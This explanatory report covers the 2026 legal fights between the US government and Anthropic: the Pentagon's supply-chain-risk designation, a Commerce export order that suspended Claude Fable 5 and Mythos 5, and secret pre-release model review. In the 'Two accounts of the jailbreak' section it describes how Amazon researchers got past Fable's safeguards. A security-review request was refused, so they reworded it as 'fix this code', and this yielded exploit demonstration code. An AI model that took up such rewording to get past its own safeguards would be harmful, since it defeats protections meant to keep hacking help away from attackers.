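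The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted usage limits for two years without raising a supply chain concern, and it kept negotiating after the designation. In her view, the government was seeking a deal in private while punishing Anthropic in public.

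She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute. Its wording, an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, suggests hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. The Pentagon's technical argument had also changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", but conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models.

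The Pentagon had also failed to follow proper procedure. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written it. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer before the government labeled it a risk. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. A similar principle had helped the wind-farm company Ralls in 2014.

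Judge Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. But she held that even "maximum deference" could not make up for the lack of a reason to suspect sabotage, and called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security". As in the Xiaomi case of 2021, the judge found that the evidence did not meet the test Congress had set.

Lin rejected one important claim by Anthropic, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.

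### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military purchasing during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier might be reason enough for the exclusion.

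In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the 2018 act. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Katsas's majority opinion, which Rao joined, relied on three facts. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. And a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

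Whether this counts as a "supply chain risk" depended mainly on the meaning of two verbs. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, quotes the key passages in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, and what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Under these definitions, a company that builds a model to decline certain tasks controls the product in a way that denies some uses of it, even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

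The majority also gave the department "more deference" because the questions involved national security assessments. It treated balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the defence secretary's job.

The court rejected both constitutional claims. On due process, it held that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them. The 2018 act allows officials to delay notice when the need is urgent. Anthropic (2026), in its brief to the court, said that it received the determination itself on 19 March, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it. Anthropic had the department's answer to its request for reconsideration by 4 June. The company received more process than it had under section 3252, but only after Hegseth had publicly declared the decision "final", so it is doubtful that any response could have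 changed the result.

On the First Amendment, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The underlying principle is sound, because the government would struggle to buy anything controversial if every supplier who publicly turned down a contract could sue for retaliation. But the majority's contrast omits a third possible motive. Lin had found that the department acted out of anger at Anthropic's public criticism of its position.

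#### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing, Judge Karen Henderson had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that Congress had aimed the statute at "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor that can enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product, and so always qualifies as a risk.

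The majority is right that "any person" includes suppliers that are neither foreign nor enemies, since Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in 2010. But that phrase doesn't determine what conduct counts as a risk. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts usually read such a phrase in the light of the examples before it. Without that limit, mapping software that stops working when the licence expires would also "deny" the army its use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

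An agency must still find an exclusion necessary and milder measures inadequate, as the majority could reply, but this safeguard is weaker when the court also defers to the agency's judgment on those questions.

Some of the published commentary comes from people who took part in the case. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor cited in many accounts of the dispute, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did 149 former judges, a group of former service secretaries and retired officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government.

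### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Section 3252 required the government to connect Anthropic to an adversary's subversion, so government lawyers argued that the company might secretly poison a future model. Anthropic's evidence about testing and its lack of access to deployed models was a strong rebuttal to that argument. The evidence was much less useful in Washington, where the majority was concerned with restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude before delivery, because those restrictions can make the model refuse a task without any later access by Anthropic.

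The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, whose breadth and language were some of the best evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to defend as an ordinary purchasing decision.

Still, the judges disagreed about some of the same events. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem, and she gave the incident little weight. In the dispute over the overseas operation, the record showed that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin thought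 this had cleared up a misunderstanding, but the D.C. Circuit's majority still saw reason for doubt.

Deference explains part of this gap. Lin asked whether the Pentagon had a concrete reason to expect sabotage. The majority only had to decide whether the Pentagon's doubts about Claude were reasonable, and such doubts are easy to justify when a technology is new. Under the majority's approach, a company would struggle to win with evidence that its product is safe, because the Pentagon can answer that it is still uncertain.

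### Can a military depend on a supplier that may refuse?

The government's strongest argument is about planning. A commander who builds an operation around an AI model needs to know it will work. Testing cannot cover every situation, and a contractual limit may be hardest to interpret when there is least time to discuss it. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. Elected leaders and Congress already decide what the armed forces may do, and on this view a company should not add its own restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that Anthropic may criticise the government and decline its business, but faults Lin for discounting the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Lawfare found serious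 legal flaws in the government's actions but also saw "some concerning vendor reliability issues" with Claude.

Anthropic's best reply is that all this is a reason to buy a different model. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. A limit that a supplier announces in advance is also easier to plan around than a hidden one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the real-time call that Michael described was a way to grant exceptions to that policy.

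The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. That is a real concern, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it, and Lin pointed to existing rules on excluded subcontractors. Hegseth's January memorandum also gave the Pentagon a simpler remedy, which was to insist on an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. The Pentagon could have kept Claude out of new contracts for as long as Anthropic refused that clause, without calling the company a security risk.

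The reliability argument therefore justifies ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of weapons and command systems, but it does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should have avoided it in unrelated commercial work.

### Appeals and status in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court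 to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the court also suspended it.

In California, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order of 26 March without asking for an emergency suspension. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

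| Measure | Position after the two judgments |
|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation and granted relief against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Set aside; the government had conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Set aside |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | In force; rehearing request pending in November |

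In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and defence contractors can use it in their other business. The California victory did not restore Anthropic's military sales, because section 4713 alone is enough to block them.

Congress may narrow the power. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported on 30 July that a defence bill for the coming year would bar officials from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms.

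The supply chain laws let the government control what it buys, but not stop a company from offering a model to other customers. In June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, the government used export law to stop a company from doing so.

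## The export order that took two AI models offline, June 2026

Until June 2026, the US government had used export law on AI mostly to control chips. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used it against two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The department told Anthropic in a private letter that the company needed a licence before any foreigner could use the models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department dropped the requirement eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

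### From launch to withdrawal

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

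On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had got past those safeguards (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

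Lutnick required a licence for exports of either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models that night and kept its older ones running.

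The department relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Anthropic nevertheless kept consulting the government about which other partners should get Mythos 5.

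In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell officials about any malicious use it found, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also promised officials computing power for their tests and early access to its most advanced models. CFIUS obtains comparable commitments from foreign investors under a statute that provides for them, but no statute required Anthropic's.

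### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found one, but they disagree about how dangerous it was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on social media. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Unnamed sources told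 the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it.

Anthropic first gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow" technique that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. White House officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

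Anthropic added in its later account that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company ran the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of them could produce the same demonstration.

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked several models for a security review. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had been shown the research by Anthropic, concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity.

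The comparison with weaker models suggests that what Amazon demonstrated posed little threat. It does not settle whether a determined attacker could have used the technique to get more out of Fable, whose safeguards hold back capabilities far beyond Haiku's. Officials may have had this risk in mind, but they published no evidence of it. Anthropic reports that testers had found no jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous capabilities. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing office, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but the government has offered little evidence against it.

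The government's case is stronger on Anthropic's cooperation. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get the company to delay the release, and Lawfare faults Anthropic for dismissing the Amazon warning. Sacks was right that a fix was possible, though nobody could have built it in 90 minutes. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

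### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, the instrument that stopped Nvidia's A100 sales to China in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials normally use these letters to restrict sales to particular buyers, and often follow them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which deals with military intelligence services in certain countries, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on emerging technologies.

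#### Is a model "technology"?

Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit this definition best. Rozenshtein filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case but found the government's authority for the export order more plausible than its authority in that case.

However, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not specify their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this a first. The regulatory definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word presumably refers to engineering models. Lutnick also did not say which controlled items Fable and Mythos would help anyone develop, produce or use.

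The department could have avoided some of this trouble by naming the model weights as the controlled item. The weights did not need to be on the control list, because the catch-all provisions cover unlisted items. But a control on weights would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, and Rozenshtein points out that they might include the people needed to fix the fault.

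#### Is answering a prompt a "release"?

An export means sending a controlled item out of the United States or, under the deemed export rule, a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. When someone in Lyon asks Fable to draft a letter, the draft leaves the country but the model stays on its server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

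BIS had taken the same view of cloud software. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that using a program remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website in June 2026. BIS may change its position, and because ECRA exempts it from most of the APA, a judge could not overturn the change merely because BIS didn't explain it. Still, the opinions are good evidence of the regulation's ordinary meaning.

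Many members of Congress also assumed that the law did not cover remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network, as an activity separate from exporting them, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsors of the Senate version said more cautiously that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access, according to the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces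 Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

The bill was still pending when Lutnick lifted his order. The House had little reason to vote for the bill if Commerce already had the power, although courts give little weight to what a later Congress thinks an older law means, and members were mostly worried about Chinese companies renting chips.

Passing the bill would have solved the problem of authority without adding much procedure. The bill would require the department to keep two committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but not about a letter to one company, which is not a regulation. One supporter described the bill as aimed at Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, though the text covers any "foreign person".

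#### Could the answers be exports?

Commerce could argue that Fable's answers are themselves technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this argument about AI models in general. Export controls apply to information based on its content, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers on several categories of military equipment. Using only straightforward questions, the testers obtained information from every model that the arms export rules would probably control in at least one category. The exemption for published information may not apply, because a model can combine public facts into something new and sends its answer to one user. On this view, the developer is the exporter because it decides who gets access.

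This is a serious argument for controlling some answers. If Fable gave a user in Russia working plans for a controlled radar part, Anthropic might well have exported technology. But most answers are things like recipes, emails and ordinary code. Lutnick did not identify which type of answer worried him, and a ban on the whole model also stops answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Rozenshtein thinks the government could defend such a ban only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to filter out the dangerous answers, which is disputed.

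A second theory relies on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. If a rival can copy Fable this way, access might gradually transfer the model itself. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with much work, recover source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions and produces a different set of weights. The risk might justify limits on bulk use, but it is a poor reason to stop an ordinary user abroad from asking one question.

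#### Military intelligence and the rest of the world

The rule on military intelligence dates from January 2021 and covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and some heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. The text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security lets officials require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach these countries' military intelligence services or support their work.

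A German hospital is not one of these services. The government's best answer is that a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in Germany under a false name, and Anthropic might never notice. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner. The argument also has no obvious limit, because anyone might pass on what they buy, including an American who forwards Fable's answers abroad. If that possibility were enough to apply the rule, the list of countries would have little purpose.

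#### The missing comment period

The provision on emerging technologies lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls through is-informed letters, by "informing a person that a license is required for export". But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that subsection requires a notice and comment period, according to the text on FindLaw. Congress seems to have meant the letters to fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a rule, but Fable and Mythos had been out for only three days when the order came.

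On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also requested the evidence about military intelligence, and asked whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

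IEEPA would not have been a much better basis, because it exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may qualify. BIS had another quick option under ECRA. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have published a control in its temporary category, as it did for satellite-image software in 2020. The difficulty over access would have remained, but every developer could have checked whether its own model crossed the published threshold.

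### How a nationality rule became a total shutdown

On paper, the letter left most Americans free to use both models. The table applies its wording to five imaginary users.

| User | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Neither abroad nor a foreign person |
| Permanent resident in Texas | No | The regulations do not treat permanent residents as foreign |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | Yes | Deemed export to India |
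| Canadian developer in Toronto with an American employer | Yes | Export to Canada, and to a foreign person |
| US citizen on holiday in Paris | Apparently | The letter covers "any destination worldwide" |

All five lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card do not show citizenship, and R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that users can easily disguise their location. Anthropic also faced heavy penalties for mistakes, including prison for wilful violations, so few executives would have kept the service running while engineers built a way to verify citizenship.

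Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and knew that a nationality rule would do it. The officials' own statements support the first claim. According to Sacks, before turning to export law they had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it altogether. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government hardened its own security, a concern that applies to American hackers as much as foreign ones.

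ECRA does not let the Commerce Department stop an American company from selling a service to Americans in the United States. The Defense Production Act similarly gave the Biden administration no way to block a model's release. But a rule barring foreign nationals from a service can have the same effect as a domestic ban, because nearly all online services lack citizenship checks and so cannot exclude foreigners without also excluding Americans.

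Developers can weaken this power by verifying in advance which users are American, so that they could obey a similar order and keep their domestic customers. They would have to collect identity documents from millions of people, though, and could still lose part of their workforce. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. Many will already be citizens or permanent residents, so the share who would need a licence is smaller.

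### Effects on customers and foreign governments

The best-documented business loss is Legion LegalTech's. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product around Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion told a court that it had lost the tool "at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

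The shutdown also interrupted security work. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access. The organisations using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks. The department restored access first to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

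Politicians abroad saw the shutdown as a warning about depending on foreign AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. Several European politicians renewed their calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under their own countries' control.

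The day after the shutdown, a Chinese competitor, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and advertised borderless access. A Japanese competitor, Sakana, promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches, and one by the city of Rio de Janeiro, as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising but not for the models, which nobody could have trained in a day or two. It is unknown how many customers switched permanently.

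### The case for the order and the objections

Speed is the main argument in the government's favour. A public rulemaking would have taken months, during which Fable might have helped a hostile state break into banks or power grids. The department acted about a day after Amazon's warning and withdrew the order once Anthropic had built a new safeguard and CAISI had tested it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, describes this reading as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Such caution makes sense because an unnecessary suspension leaves customers without a model for a few weeks, while a successful attack may do irreversible damage.

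How persuasive Anthropic's evidence about weaker models is depends on what the government was trying to prevent. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) describes two possible tests. Officials might restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere, or they might restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's evidence matters a great deal under the first test and hardly at all under the second. The second is easier to apply because officials need not track every rival model, but it could cover almost every frontier model. Lutnick did not say which test he was using.

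Without a published standard, no other developer could tell whether its own model was at risk. An anonymous official told Axios that rival models were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model reaching its level would have to go through the government before release. That gap in ability is a sensible reason for treating Anthropic differently, but the evidence from Amazon concerned tasks that rival models could also do. An anonymous remark to a journalist also gives developers much less to rely on than a published rule would.

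Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its exclusion from military work. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. However, the department that issued the order negotiated daily and lifted it in less than three weeks, which suggests revenge was not the only motive. Clear criteria would also have helped the government here, because it could have cited them in its defense.

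In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, objects that the government restricted Fable while licensing advanced chips to China "in exchange for a cut of the take". Nvidia had permission to sell H200 chips to Chinese companies in June 2026, when Canadians could not use Fable.

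On balance, a temporary suspension was defensible if officials sincerely believed that the jailbreak exposed Mythos's full abilities, since they had about a day to find out. The case for keeping the public version offline for eighteen days is much weaker, because in that time they could have tested the claim, published the result and explained what they wanted fixed. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process, but objected to the lack of such a process here.

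### The lawsuit and Kessler's testimony

Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion claimed that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under ECRA and violated IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic, which was negotiating with the department, did not join.

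Parts of the suit were unlikely to succeed, because Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA and ECRA exempts the department from most of the APA. Legion also argued that no entry on the control list covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports, but an is-informed letter does not require a list entry. Legion's best argument was that ECRA covers exports and using Fable is not an export, but under the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel* decision it would have had to show that Lutnick broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Skipping the comment period comes closest to such a violation. The government could have answered that the rule on military intelligence was enough by itself to support the order, and that the phrase "unacceptable risk" leaves the judgment to officials. The order may therefore have rested on a poor reading of the law and still been hard to overturn.

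No judge decided the case, because Legion dropped it once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said afterwards that every company building on American AI "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can use the same theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will not have a ruling to rely on. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate, but the plaintiff has to keep the case going and show that it expects to suffer the same harm again. A developer that wants its model back has good reason to settle instead, so later disputes could also end without a ruling.

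Congress questioned an official before any court did. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for is-informed letters. This fairly describes the rule on military intelligence, but it does not answer the objection about emerging technologies, since ECRA requires an interagency process to identify them.

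Kessler also denied that the department had acted on Amazon's word alone, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handles such assessments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

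Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary review of new models that President Trump had set up ten days before the Anthropic letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

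## Voluntary model review under unpublished rules, June to December 2026

The review that Kessler wanted developers to join is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can let the government examine their most capable models before release, and one clause disclaims any licence requirement. By early December officials had delayed a major OpenAI release and reportedly rejected or pulled back several other models, but they had not published the rules they were applying.

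### What the order set up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to build the system. The Pentagon was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments had to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting CISA and the president's cyber and science advisers. The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, although its own office had tested unreleased models since 2024.

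The tests concern hacking and defence against it. A model that could help someone design a pathogen falls outside the definition if its cyber abilities are modest, whereas Biden's 2023 order covered both biological and cyber risks.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Early access is meant to let hospitals, banks and utilities find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers have the same tool. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate that work, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in its 2027 budget.

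Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day review comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners". Many press accounts wrongly placed it before public release. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October would give it to the government on 1 September. The order does not specify when everyone else gets the model, nor does it define "trusted partner", so a developer and the government could in principle keep a model within a chosen group indefinitely.

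In a related memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Pentagon thus became an examiner of these models, through the NSA, while trying to buy them and fighting one of their developers in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the missing framework

The first prominent case came before the framework existed. OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, more than a month before the departments' deadline of 1 August. According to the company's announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and at their request was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI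 had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

The delay lasted twelve days. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as entities the government had vetted. Letting officials choose the customers would be a much larger concession than telling officials who they are.

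The request also went further than the order. Section 3 provides for government access before trusted partners receive a model, but in this case the government delayed the later release to the public.

The departments reportedly finished the framework in early August and chose not to release it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the safety measures were secret and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Several senators wrote to ask for details. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which had lost access to Fable during an evaluation.

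The review seems to have become stricter. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he does not name them or explain what "rejected" meant for a developer that was formally free to go ahead.

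### Whether this amounts to licensing

People with quite different politics have called the system licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, described "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI announced its limited preview. An article by Conner for the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, reached the same view over the summer. The law firm Ropes & Gray was milder in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calling the system "voluntary in form" but backed by significant institutional machinery.

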